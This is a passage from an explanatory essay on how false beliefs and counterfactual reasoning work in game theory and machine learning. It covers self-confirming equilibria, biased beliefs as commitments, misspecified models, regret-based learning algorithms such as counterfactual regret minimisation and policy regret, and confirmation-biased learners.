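The two concepts can describe the same behaviour in different ways. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomers stay out, but in it they are right that the baker would start a price war if one of them entered. It is hard to see why he would choose to lose money like that. Fudenberg and Levine raise this objection about a similar game between a government and an investor, and think it more sensible to suppose that the government is mistaken about what the investor would do.

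Some self-confirming equilibria produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium can. Suppose many towns each have a baker who would share the market with a newcomer. Some newcomers know this and enter, while others expect a price war and stay out. If those who stay out never learn how the entrants fared, they can go on expecting a price war indefinitely. In a Nash equilibrium, all the newcomers would know that entering is profitable and would enter.

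The 1993 paper also claimed to give general conditions under which the two concepts lead to the same outcomes. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of its theorems and proved a replacement with a stricter condition. The correction doesn't affect the basic idea that people can keep false beliefs about things they never observe.

Fudenberg and Levine call such false beliefs "superstitions". One of their examples simplifies a model by Alesina and Angeletos. A government that redistributes income heavily sees that people invest little, and it concludes that they would invest little under any policy. Its present policy gives it a payoff of 1.5, and it thinks switching to low redistribution would give it 1. If it did switch, people would invest and its payoff would be 2, but it never observes this because it keeps its present policy.

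In these examples, the superstition harms the people who hold it. Experiments suggest such losses can be large. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other person rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Researchers have paid a lot of attention to the money people lose by rejecting offers they find insulting, but Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which other offers people would have accepted.

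The definition of a self-confirming equilibrium covers beliefs about other players and chance events, and assumes that players know their own strategies. The same reasoning partly applies to the baker's belief about himself, since no event contradicts it as long as everyone stays out. However, he has a source of information that the newcomers may lack, because he can imagine the new shop, compare his payoffs of 2 and 1, and realise what he would do.

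Fudenberg and Levine discuss a stricter concept, *rationalizable* self-confirming equilibrium, for players who are nearly certain of one another's payoffs. In a game as short as this one, it rules out the newcomers' mistake, because they could deduce that the baker would share. The baker already knows his own payoffs, so even if he never sees evidence against his false belief, he may give it up if he thinks about it enough.

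### Mistakes and experiments

One way to deal with untested plans is to assume that everyone occasionally slips. Selten (1975) introduced this idea, known as the *trembling hand*, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. His earlier concept of "perfect" equilibrium was meant to rule out unreasonable behaviour at points that players never reach, but he found that it didn't remove every difficulty. Under the newer concept, a player's strategy must still be a best response when the other players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability.

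Suppose newcomers stay out except for a 5% chance of entering by mistake. The baker then expects 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.90 a year if he plans to share the market, and 3.85 if he plans a price war. If the chance of a mistake is ε, sharing is better by exactly ε, however small ε is, so the equilibrium with the threatened price war fails Selten's test. If newcomers never made mistakes, both plans would bring 4 and he would have no reason to prefer either.

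This calculation treats the newcomers' behaviour as fixed. If they can read the baker's plan, they will respond to it, and he will earn 2 a year rather than 3.90 if he plans to share. He may therefore want to bind himself to a plan that fails the test.

Selten uses mistakes to test equilibria, and these can be as rare as one likes. Real mistakes also give people data, so it matters how often they happen. They can correct superstitions, just as random exploration can correct a program that would otherwise never take the $10. Deliberate experiments can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Levine explain that players who care enough about the future will try unusual moves and learn what happens one step away from their normal play. They may remain wrong about what would happen two or more steps away, because they rarely get there.

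Mistakes can also mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency sets policy for two countries competing for foreign investment, and its policy is to grant investors a monopoly. Now and then one country gets a government that refuses, and investors put all their money into the other. From this data, the agency estimates that a country gets 3.3 on average if it grants a monopoly and nothing if it doesn't, counting the investors' profits as well as the country's own benefit. But if both countries refused, investors would have nowhere better to go, so they would invest anyway and each country would get 4. The agency has correctly measured what happens when one country departs from the policy, but this doesn't show what would happen if both did.

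Experiments of this sort reveal that a belief is false only if its holder, or someone responding to her, takes the relevant action. A superstition that makes a bad policy look attractive tends to end sooner. Fudenberg and Levine describe a dictator who takes all of the peasants' corn in wartime and a quarter of it in peacetime. His adviser notices that the high tax raises four times as much and recommends it for every year. The peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the dictator discovers his mistake.

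### Delusions that work as commitments

The baker's belief about himself changes what the newcomers expect, but not what he would do. Other false beliefs do change their holder's behaviour. If the baker wrongly thought that a price war would bring him 3, he would start one when a newcomer entered. "Had you entered, I would have fought" would then be true, and his mistake would be about how much a price war would earn him.

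Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study how false beliefs about an opponent's play can benefit the people who hold them. Each player has a function ψ that distorts her beliefs, so that if her opponent plays s, she thinks he plays ψ(s) and chooses her best reply to that. Two players are in a *biased-belief equilibrium* if each is playing a best reply to what she thinks the other is doing, and neither would gain from a different ψ once the other had adjusted to it. They also require that a player who misjudges her opponent still gets the direction right when he changes his play, and they add a condition to exclude implausible adjustments.

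For example, suppose Anna and Ben own competing firms with no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. But if Anna is convinced that Ben produces nothing, she produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. Ben knows this, and his best reply is to produce 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so Anna earns 1/8 and Ben earns 1/16.

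Anna does better than if she had known the truth. With accurate beliefs, she would want to cut her output to 3/8 when Ben produces 1/4. Ben would expect this and produce more, and they would end up back at 1/3 each. Her false belief keeps her output high, just as a binding contract would. Heller and Winter show that every game has an equilibrium of this type, in which one player has a fixed belief and the other has accurate beliefs.

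The delusion no longer helps Anna if Ben has it too, because both firms then produce 1/2, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. It also doesn't help her if Ben can't tell that she has it, because he then produces his usual 1/3 and she earns only 1/12. If he recognises her delusion with probability q, she earns q/8 + (1 − q)/12 on average, which is more than 1/9 only if q is above two-thirds. Heller and Winter prove that their results still hold if players recognise each other's biases with high enough probability.

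Ben can protect himself by assuming that every competitor produces 1/3 and ignoring any evidence to the contrary. He will then keep producing 1/3, and Anna's delusion will cost her money. His assumption is correct whenever his competitor has accurate beliefs. Heller and Winter use stubborn beliefs like this to show that every Nash equilibrium is also the outcome of some biased-belief equilibrium. In the baker's town, newcomers would be equally hard to deter if they entered every year without finding out what the baker believed.

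Sometimes both players gain from false beliefs. Suppose two shops stand at the ends of a street one unit long, customers live evenly along it, and each customer buys one item from the shop with the lower total of price and walking distance. If both shopkeepers know each other's prices, each charges 1 and earns 1/2. If each charges 1.5 because he thinks the other is charging 2, each earns 3/4. A shopkeeper who knew the other's real price could cut his own to 1.25 and earn about 0.78 if the other didn't react. In Heller and Winter's construction, the shopkeepers ignore price rises but overreact to price cuts, so a cut would set off a damaging response. As with the baker, nobody sees the reaction that keeps the arrangement going.

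Heller and Winter find that this sort of optimism is common in their equilibria, although players are pessimistic in some less common games. Distorted beliefs don't change the outcome if one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, so they can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Anna's belief is stable against rivals, since an owner with accurate beliefs would earn less in her place. But the evidence should undermine it, because she expects a price of 1/2 and sees a price of 1/4 every day. Heller and Winter suggest that people maintain beliefs like hers by avoiding certain sources of information, by following an ideology, or by being naive or narcissistic. They also describe a process in which people copy the beliefs of whoever is doing well. That could spread Anna's belief to other owners, but it doesn't explain how they would keep overlooking the price.

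The beliefs in Heller and Winter's model are about the opponent. Anna's commitment to producing 1/2 would work equally well if it came from a false belief about herself, because Ben cares only about how much she produces.

### Competition between wrong models of the world

Anna would have trouble keeping her belief because it doesn't fit the prices she sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe people who learn from data but whose range of hypotheses may leave out the truth. Each person adopts the hypothesis in her range that best fits her data, and acts on it. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, everyone does this, and their resulting actions produce the data. One can then ask whether people with a better range of hypotheses would displace them.

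Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study successive generations of people who each face a decision on their own. Everyone learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Then a few people start to consider a wider range of hypotheses. The old equilibrium *resists* this mutation if the population can return to its earlier behavior.

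Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that every self-confirming equilibrium resists every such mutation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the old model fits the data perfectly. Newcomers may consider the truth, but it fits no better than the old model, so they need not act differently. A false belief about an action that nobody takes can therefore survive even when some people are open to giving it up. The result assumes that nobody has to experiment. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that forced experiments would make people abandon the false belief if another action were better, but they expect this to happen slowly.

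A false belief can persist even if it does not fit the data well. In one of their examples, workers choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5. Their average income equals their effort, and income above 16/3 is taxed at a much higher rate. Workers who think the tax rate is the same at every income underestimate the tax on an extra dollar and choose 5. The payoffs, after tax and the cost of effort, are roughly as follows.

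| Belief about the tax | Effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every income (false) | 5 | 2.60 |
| Rate rises smoothly with income (false) | 3 | 2.50 |
| Low rate, then a high rate above a threshold (true) | 4 | 2.80 |

Now a few workers consider that the rate might rise smoothly. The data come from people with incomes near the threshold, where the rate rises sharply, so these workers assume it rises sharply everywhere. This second mistake makes them cut their effort too far and end up worse off than the others, so the original mistake survives. Workers who understood the threshold would earn more than either group, and their numbers would grow.

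Competitors who do badly can also end a false belief, because everyone else can learn from what happens when they take an unusual action. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that this can lead people with the old model to change what they do, even if the competitors' model never becomes popular.

Each worker's payoff in this example depends only on her own effort, so the false belief has no advantage over the true one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) applies a similar test to games, and accurate models can fail it. The paper calls an established model *evolutionarily stable* against a new one if people who hold the established model earn at least as much on average as those who hold the new one, as long as few enough people hold the new one.

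Suppose Clara enters the market that Anna and Ben were in, where she faces one accurate competitor at a time. The price now fluctuates randomly but still averages 1 minus total output. Clara wrongly thinks that each extra unit of output lowers the price by only half a unit, and she estimates everything else about demand from the prices she sees. By He and Libgober's formulas, she produces 1/2, her competitor produces 1/4, and the average price is 1/4. She concludes that the average price is 5/8 − (total output)/2, which also gives 1/4, so unlike Anna, she sees the average price she expected.

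Clara earns 1/8 on average, while accurate competitors who meet each other earn 1/9. She may tell herself, "If I had produced 0.1 less, the price would have been 0.05 higher." In fact, with her competitor's output unchanged, it would have been 0.1 higher. Her outcome counterfactual about an action she did not take is false, and she earns more because she believes it. Evidence will not contradict the belief as long as she and her competitors keep producing the same amounts, and accurate rivals will not outcompete those who hold it as long as few people do.

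She can still learn despite her mistake. If demand rises so that the average price is 2 minus total output, she will revise her estimate, double her output to 1 and earn 1/2, whereas accurate competitors would earn 4/9 against each other. Someone with a fixed belief that made her produce 1/2 in every market would earn only 3/8. He and Libgober prove that, in some environments where conditions vary, an accurate model is vulnerable only to wrong models that let people keep learning.

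They also construct a belief that does as well as any false belief can against an accurate population. It resembles what psychologists call an illusion of control. Someone who holds it thinks that the price depends on her own output but not on her competitor's, and that if she produces a, the average price will be (1 − a)/2. She therefore produces 1/2 and, like Clara, sees the expected price of 1/4 when she meets an accurate competitor.

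This illusion cannot spread to every owner, because when two owners who have it meet, they produce 1/2 each and earn nothing. If a fraction p of owners have the illusion and owners meet at random, those with the illusion earn (1 − p)/8 on average, while accurate owners earn (1 − p)/9 + p/16. These averages are equal when p is 2/11, so the illusion can spread until about 18% of owners have it. Above that level, accurate owners earn more.

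A wrong model's advantage also depends on other people knowing who holds it. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober show that no wrong model can earn more than the accurate one if nobody can tell which model a competitor holds, everyone faces the same game, and everyone knows how others play on average. Everyone then faces the same mix of competitors, and people with the accurate model already choose the best reply to that mix.

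None of these players is wrong about which moves are available. The rules allow Clara to produce less and the baker to start a price war. The models therefore support the claim that some false beliefs about what would happen, or about what one would do, are useful, but they don't show that a player gains by believing she has options she lacks.

The illusion of control may not be an illusion if its holder is considering what would happen if she were known for producing 1/3. Accurate competitors would respond by producing 1/3 themselves, and the price would be 1/3, as she thinks. She is wrong only about a change that they don't anticipate. If she produced 1/3 just once, while her competitor was still producing 1/4, the price would be 5/12. As in Newcomb's problem, her false belief makes up for a habit of evaluating each choice as if nobody had predicted it. An owner with accurate beliefs who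 chose the output she wanted to be known for would also pick 1/2 and earn 1/8. But she would have to stick to it, knowing that she could earn slightly more by cutting her output to 3/8 until her competitors noticed.

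## Learning algorithms that ask what another action would have earned

A business owner who knows how her competitors respond can work out in advance how much to produce. An agent without that knowledge has to learn from its own past choices, and it often needs to know whether a different choice would have turned out better.

Working out which action earned a reward is hardest when the reward comes long after the action. A chess program may make forty moves before it wins, and its learning algorithm then has to determine which of those moves to make more often. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. Rehn (2021) argues in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent needs a flawed self-model to solve the problem efficiently, and that this explains why people believe in free will.

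### Which action earned the reward

Suppose a delivery robot charges its battery, plays a tune, and takes the lift to the third floor, where it hands over a parcel and gets a reward of 1. The simplest method gives all three actions equal credit, so the robot becomes as likely to repeat the tune as the charging. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, gave equal credit to every move in a game. This works if a program can play a huge number of games, because a useless move turns up in lost games about as often as in won ones.

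Another common method gives more credit to later actions. In Rehn's example of how this can fail, an investor puts on a tie, learns at the office that one of his assets crashed overnight, and blames the tie.

A robot with a good model of cause and effect can learn faster by simulating the same trip with one action left out. If it leaves out the tune, the parcel still arrives, but if it leaves out the charging, the battery runs out in the lift. If the model is accurate, one delivery is enough to show that the tune was useless.

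Rehn argues that the simulated robot takes an action the real robot did not take, and that nothing inside the simulation causes it to do so. He thinks people constantly imagine themselves in this way and come to believe that they really can act without prior causes. From a deterministic point of view this self-model is false, but he calls it necessary, because without it people could not work out which of their actions had mattered.

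The simulation is useful, but the robot can run it as a supposition. It correctly learns that the parcel would have arrived without the tune, and it could store this next to an accurate record of why its code made it play the tune.

Rehn's wording allows for this, since he says that efficient agents must "believe that—or at least act as if" they have a free will that defies causality. An agent that acts as if it had left out the tune, but only during a calculation, is just supposing that it had. He also says that planning, at least in its basic form, doesn't require an agent to think it could have done something it didn't do, because the action it imagines may be the one it goes on to take.

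He even concludes that people don't need to believe in freedom from prior causes, because they usually mean something else by "free". He calls this *value freedom*, and it is high when an agent's options seem about equally good. To measure it, he turns the agent's estimates of its options into probabilities P<sub>i</sub>, with better options getting higher probabilities, and calculates

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> P<sub>i</sub>.

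If a woman on a lawn is asked to raise her arm and nothing depends on it, her two options are equal, so the entropy of her choice, H, is 1 bit. If she is at a cliff edge, someone threatens to push her off unless she raises her arm, and her probability of raising it is 99%, H is about 0.08 bits. A deterministic agent can have high value freedom. If "I could have done otherwise" means that another option looked about as good, it is often true.

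Rehn may still be right about where the belief in free will comes from. People who often imagine having acted differently might come to believe that they could have. In that case the belief would be a by-product of useful simulations, which would work just as well without it.

### Pretending to have had a different goal

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to point A on a table. At first it almost never succeeds, so it gets too few rewards to learn which movements help. On one attempt, the puck stops at point B.

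In a technique called *hindsight experience replay*, the program relabels this attempt as though B had been the target, and counts it as a success. The program is learning to reach any target, so it can learn from the attempt how to reach B. After many such attempts, it can push the puck to many places, and eventually to A.

The relabelled record lists the wrong target for the arm, but it correctly shows that these movements sent the puck to B, and the program learns from that. The program would learn just as well if it also recorded that the real target was A.

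Relabelling can mislead if the original goal affected the result. Suppose a person saw that the arm was aiming for A and tried to help by nudging the puck that way, but the nudge sent it to B. If the arm had been aiming for B, the person would have nudged the puck differently. Relabelling can also mislead if luck affected the result. If a draught blew the puck to B, the program will overrate the movements that came before it.

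### Regret as a number

If a learner can see what other players did, it may not need an elaborate simulation to evaluate its past moves. It can calculate how each alternative move would have done against theirs. In algorithms of this kind, *regret* is the algorithm's estimate of the payoff another action would have earned, minus the payoff received.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published a family of such algorithms in 2000 under the name *regret matching*. In the simplest one, the average regret for an action k after t rounds is

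D<sub>t</sub>(k) = (1/t) Σ<sub>τ ≤ t</sub> [u(k, s<sub>τ</sub>) − u(a<sub>τ</sub>, s<sub>τ</sub>)],

where a<sub>τ</sub> is what the player did in round τ, s<sub>τ</sub> is what the others did, and u is the player's payoff. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors gets 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. She plays rock against paper and then paper against scissors, so she loses both rounds and her total is −2.

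| Action | Total against the same two moves | Total regret | Probability next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Scissors | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |

Hart and Mas-Colell show that this rule has a property that James Hannan proved possible in 1957. Whatever the other players do, the player's average payoff will in the long run be at least as high as any single action would have earned against their actual moves.

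Their main algorithm uses a finer comparison. For instance, it calculates what the player would have earned by playing paper every time she played rock, with everything else unchanged. If all the players use it, the pattern of their play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, each player sees a signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring their own signal as long as the others obey theirs.

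None of this requires a belief that the player could have done otherwise. Calculating the regret of 3 for scissors requires only what the player did and the facts that scissors beats paper and ties with scissors.

A player doesn't need to know what her other moves would have earned. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell describe a version for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received. To estimate what scissors would have earned in the rounds when she played rock, such a player uses her payoffs from the rounds when she played scissors. She multiplies each of those payoffs by the probability she gave rock in that round, divided by the probability she gave scissors. If those probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8, the payoff counts for a quarter of its value.

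This version still leads to correlated equilibrium. The player compares her actions without simulating any round with a different action, so a learner doesn't need Rehn's simulations if it has time to try each action often enough.

### Decision points a player rarely reaches

Poker is harder than rock-paper-scissors because a player makes a series of decisions, each depending on her cards and the betting so far. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues adapted regret matching to such games in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, keeps a separate set of regrets for every decision point.

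However, a player's habits may keep her from reaching some of these points. Suppose she folds a pair of twos 99 times in 100, and when she stays in, the cards and her opponent's play lead to a particular later decision half the time. She then reaches that decision in only 0.5% of the hands in which she has the twos. If the program gave the decision that little weight, it would learn slowly how to play there, and it might never learn that folding the twos was a mistake.

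Zinkevich and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the player's own contribution to reaching the decision. The regret for an action a at a decision point I comes to

R<sub>T</sub>(I, a) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t ≤ T</sub> w<sub>t</sub>(I) · [u<sub>t</sub>(a, I) − u<sub>t</sub>(I)].

Here w<sub>t</sub>(I) is the probability that the cards and the other players would lead to I if she did everything she could to get there. u<sub>t</sub>(I) is the value of her usual play from I onwards, and u<sub>t</sub>(a, I) is that value if she always chooses a at I. Given that she holds a pair of twos, the weight in the example is 0.5 instead of 0.005. If raising would earn 4 more than her usual play, the program adds 2 instead of 0.02 to the total regret for raising.

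This is false as a description of the player, because she hardly ever steers towards that decision. But the program doesn't use it as one. It also calculates her average strategy, weighting each round by how likely she really was to steer towards the decision. Suppose she did so with probability 0.9 in one round and always called, then did so with probability 0.1 in the next and always folded. Her average strategy is to call 90% of the time. Weighting the rounds equally, as if she always steered there, would wrongly give 50%. The method therefore needs a supposition about the player for one calculation and the truth about her for the other.

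Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion game states, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. In less than 14 days on four processors, it produced a strategy that would lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a perfect opponent within the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. Faster variants such as CFR+ have since replaced the original and contributed to several milestones in games with hidden information.

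### When the other player would have responded

These calculations hold the other players' moves or strategies fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm changes the learner's past moves but keeps the opponent's the same. In poker, it lets an opponent respond within a hand according to his current strategy, but it assumes that he would have used the same strategies in later hands.

That assumption fails if opponents learn or retaliate. Suppose a learner plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

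If the learner cooperates throughout, so does the opponent, and the learner earns 30. To evaluate steady defection, the algorithm pairs ten defections with the ten cooperative moves the opponent actually made, and gets 50. But a learner who defected every time would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

| Learner's action in all ten rounds | Algorithm's figure | What it would really have earned |
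|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Defect | 50 | 14 |

So the algorithm assigns defection a regret of 20, when defecting would have left the learner 16 worse off.

Each step in the calculation is true by itself. If the learner had defected in round four, it would have earned 5 in that round, because the opponent couldn't have known in advance. But the calculation leaves out that he would have retaliated in round five, so adding up the ten rounds gives a false claim about what the learner would have earned by defecting in all of them.

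The learner now starts to defect, and its payoff falls to 1 a round. This drop would correct the error if the learner had treated the 50 as a forecast, but regret matching only compares actions within each round. Once the opponent is defecting, cooperating would earn 0 and defecting earns 1, so defecting still looks better. The algorithm doesn't account for how the learner's move in one round affects the opponent's move in the next.

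*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when both players are learners. If both keep their ordinary regret low, they end up defecting. Two players who use tit-for-tat earn three times as much, but their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so this measure rates their play as worse.

### Why the same assumption works in poker

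The assumption does much less harm in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two copies of a learning program, Dana and Eli, train by playing such a game against each other, and after many rounds each has an average regret below some small number ε. Zinkevich and colleagues cite a well-known theorem that Dana and Eli's average strategies are then within 2ε of an equilibrium.

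To see why, let v be Dana's average payoff during training.

1. Dana's regret is below ε, so no strategy would have earned her more than v + ε against Eli's average strategy.
2. Eli's regret is also below ε, so no strategy of his would have held her below v − ε against her average strategy.
3. If they both use their average strategies from now on, Dana gets between v − ε and v + ε.
4. So neither of them can gain more than 2ε by switching to something else.

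The regrets in this proof are still misleading about how training would have gone. In rock-paper-scissors, Dana's program may calculate that she would have broken even by always playing rock, since Eli played each move about equally often. But if she had, his program would have switched to paper, and she would have lost nearly every round. The proof only requires the correct result for rock against Eli's average strategy, which the program does calculate.

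In a zero-sum game, the players also have no gains from cooperation to lose. Dana's payoffs during training don't matter, because training is meant to produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of calculation also leads both players to an equilibrium, but there they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

### Counting the opponent's response

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when an opponent adapts. It compares the player's result with what the player would have earned if they could "secretly play" different moves while the opponent still reacted to the original ones. An algorithm could even keep its regret low by finding an action that makes the opponent give every choice a bad result in the next round, and repeating it forever, because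 all the alternatives would then look equally bad.

They proposed measuring *policy regret* instead, which compares the player's total with what it would have earned if it had used another action from the start and the opponent had responded to that. In terms of payoffs, it is

max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a, …, a) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>),

where u<sub>t</sub> can depend on everything the player has done up to round t. Against tit-for-tat, the first sum is 30 for cooperation and 14 for defection. A learner who cooperates for ten rounds therefore has a policy regret of 0.

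No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because some opponents permanently punish a single action. Suppose an algorithm has probability p of starting with a particular action, and its opponent responds to that action by making every later round as bad as possible. Over T rounds, the algorithm loses on average about pT more than it would have by starting with a different action. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all of its actions do equally badly.

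If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, however, the algorithm can solve this problem simply by repeating each action it picks for a block of more than m rounds and learning only from the block's average payoff. The opponent has time to respond to the new action, so the payoffs in most of the block reflect what the action earns when played repeatedly.

Against tit-for-tat, a ten-round block earns the following amounts.

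| Previous block | Cooperate in this block | Defect in this block |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 14 |
| Defected | 27 | 10 |

Cooperation now looks better whatever the learner did before, as it would with any block longer than two rounds. The agent that took a $10 bill when a predictor would have rewarded a habit of taking $5 had the same problem. Its experiments were too brief and unpredictable for anyone to respond to.

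Blocks make learning slower. For a standard algorithm called EXP3, total ordinary regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds T, while the block version's policy regret grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give an ordinary regret of 1,000 for EXP3 and a policy regret of 10,000 for the block version.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm sometimes cannot keep both kinds of regret low. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner's ordinary regret for not defecting goes up by 1 or 2 each time it cooperates. It can keep that regret low only by almost never cooperating, and then it earns about 1 a round when it could have earned 3.

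The 2018 paper also shows that the conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that change only slightly in response to the last few moves. Assuming that the opponent's behavior stays fixed is then nearly accurate over a short period. But two such learners will still end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither evaluates the policy of cooperating for as long as the other does.

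Liu and colleagues propose a measure that takes such strategies into account. It compares the learner's results with those of strategies that respond to earlier moves, against opponents who also respond. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have little regret. Keeping regret low is impossible in general unless players' memories are limited in certain ways, and even then the calculation is difficult. In experiments, though, their algorithms led to more cooperation in games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by working together. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to learners that make a series of decisions in each round without seeing everything that happens.

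Over time, researchers have replaced a false assumption about what another action would have earned with more accurate estimates. The newer methods help because they are more accurate, and an agent can use them regardless of whether it believes it could have done otherwise.

### Whether imagined alternatives add anything

An agent with unlimited reasoning power may not need counterfactuals about the past. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson prove a result of this kind in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (2011), using a model that Gilboa and Samuelson had developed with David Schmeidler. In the model, a reasoner gives weights to hypotheses about the world, discards those that the evidence refutes, and predicts from the rest.

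Suppose a gardener watered her fern and it lived. She wonders what would have happened if she hadn't. She gives weight to only two hypotheses, "all unwatered plants die" and "all unwatered plants die except cacti". Both fit what she has seen, and both imply that the fern would have died. Adding "the unwatered fern died" to her records, as if she had observed it, wouldn't change any of her predictions, because it doesn't refute either hypothesis.

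If she had also given some weight to "ferns survive without water", the imagined observation would have refuted it. But then she wouldn't have been certain that the fern would have died, so she couldn't have justified adding the observation. The proof shows that, in general, a counterfactual that follows from what the reasoner already believes can't tell her anything new.

Some reasoners in the model can't form counterfactual beliefs. The gardener can't if she gives weight only to complete histories of the world, because she watered the fern in every history that fits the facts, and none of those histories includes what would have happened if she hadn't. She may still predict the future perfectly well.

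Di Tillio and colleagues stress that she still has to compare her options before she decides, by predicting what would happen if she watered the fern and what would happen if she left it dry. They suggest that later thoughts about the dry fern may be merely left over from that comparison.

They also suggest two ways such thoughts could be useful. First, a person may fill in the missing result using extra assumptions, which can improve her predictions if the assumptions are good. But people may fill it in to suit what they already think, as they seem to do with counterfactuals about politics. Second, a person who can't consider every hypothesis at once may think of a new one only when she asks what would have happened.

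The robot with the parcel is limited in this last way. Its model of the building already implies that the tune was useless, but the robot doesn't know this until it runs the simulation. So neither Rehn's simulations nor the belief is necessary, although a robot with little time and few deliveries to learn from could still gain a lot from the simulations.

An agent with limited time also has to decide which alternatives to imagine. People tend to imagine better ones. If someone starts an argument by being rude, we think about what would have happened if he had been tactful, but we seldom imagine a tactful person being rude. Icard, Cushman and Knobe, in *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, used computer simulations to test whether this habit is useful.

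They gave each of five simulated agents a set of actions with unknown chances of success. In four out of every five trials, the agent imagined taking an action and saw whether it would have succeeded. In the fifth, it acted for real. The agents differed in which actions they imagined:

- those they rated highly
- those they rated poorly
- those they could learn most about
- a blend of highly rated and little-known actions
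- actions picked at random

The first agent was about seven times as likely to imagine an action it gave an 80% chance of success as one it gave a 60% chance.

On average across many environments with 25 actions, this agent chose better than the one that tried to learn as much as possible, which did only slightly better than the random one. It was less accurate about the actions as a whole, but most of its errors were about bad actions. An agent doesn't need to know which of two terrible actions is worse if it won't take either. The agent made these errors because it spent its limited time on the actions that mattered, and the errors themselves didn't help it.

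Imagining good actions worked less well when nearly all of the 25 actions were bad and a few were excellent. The agent tended to find a fairly good action and keep thinking about it, so it missed a better one. The preference for imagining good actions also stopped mattering if the agent could examine about ten of the 25 closely just before choosing. The blend did best in almost every setting.

All five agents imagined alternatives, so the experiments don't measure how much an agent gains from imagining them compared with not doing so. The imagined results were also unusually reliable, because the computer drew them from each action's true chance of success. This gave the agents information they didn't already have. A person who imagines having been more tactful has to supply the other person's reply herself. If she is wrong about how that person would have reacted, imagining the conversation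 repeatedly will only make her more confident in her mistaken belief.

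## Learners who overrate the option they chose

In some experiments, a person picks one of two symbols and then sees what both paid, so she doesn't have to imagine what the other choice would have brought. If she learned equally from everything she saw, her estimates would approach what the symbols really pay. But people's choices suggest that they give more weight to results that favour the symbol they picked, and so overrate it. In computer simulations, learners with this bias often earn more than learners with accurate estimates.

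### Unequal learning rates

The usual model of such learning keeps a value V for each option, which estimates what the option pays on average. After a payoff R, the new value is

V + α(R − V),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An unbiased learner uses the same rate for all news. A learner with a *confirmation bias* uses a higher rate for news that favours her choice than for news against it. Bad news about the other option also favours her choice, so the rates are reversed for the option she didn't choose. For example, her rates might be:

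| | Paid more than expected | Paid less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Option she chose | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Option she didn't choose | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose she values both options at 0.5 and both pay 1. The value of the chosen option rises by 0.3 × 0.5 to 0.65, and the value of the other rises by 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.55. If both options pay nothing instead, the values fall to 0.45 and 0.35. Either way, the two options gave identical results, but she now rates the one she chose 0.1 higher.

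The learner knows exactly what the other option would have paid this time. If the options are equally good, she is wrong about what choosing the other one would pay on average. Unlike the newcomers who expected a price war, she sees the evidence against her belief but gives it too little weight. A written tally of the payoffs would expose the error.

### The bias in people

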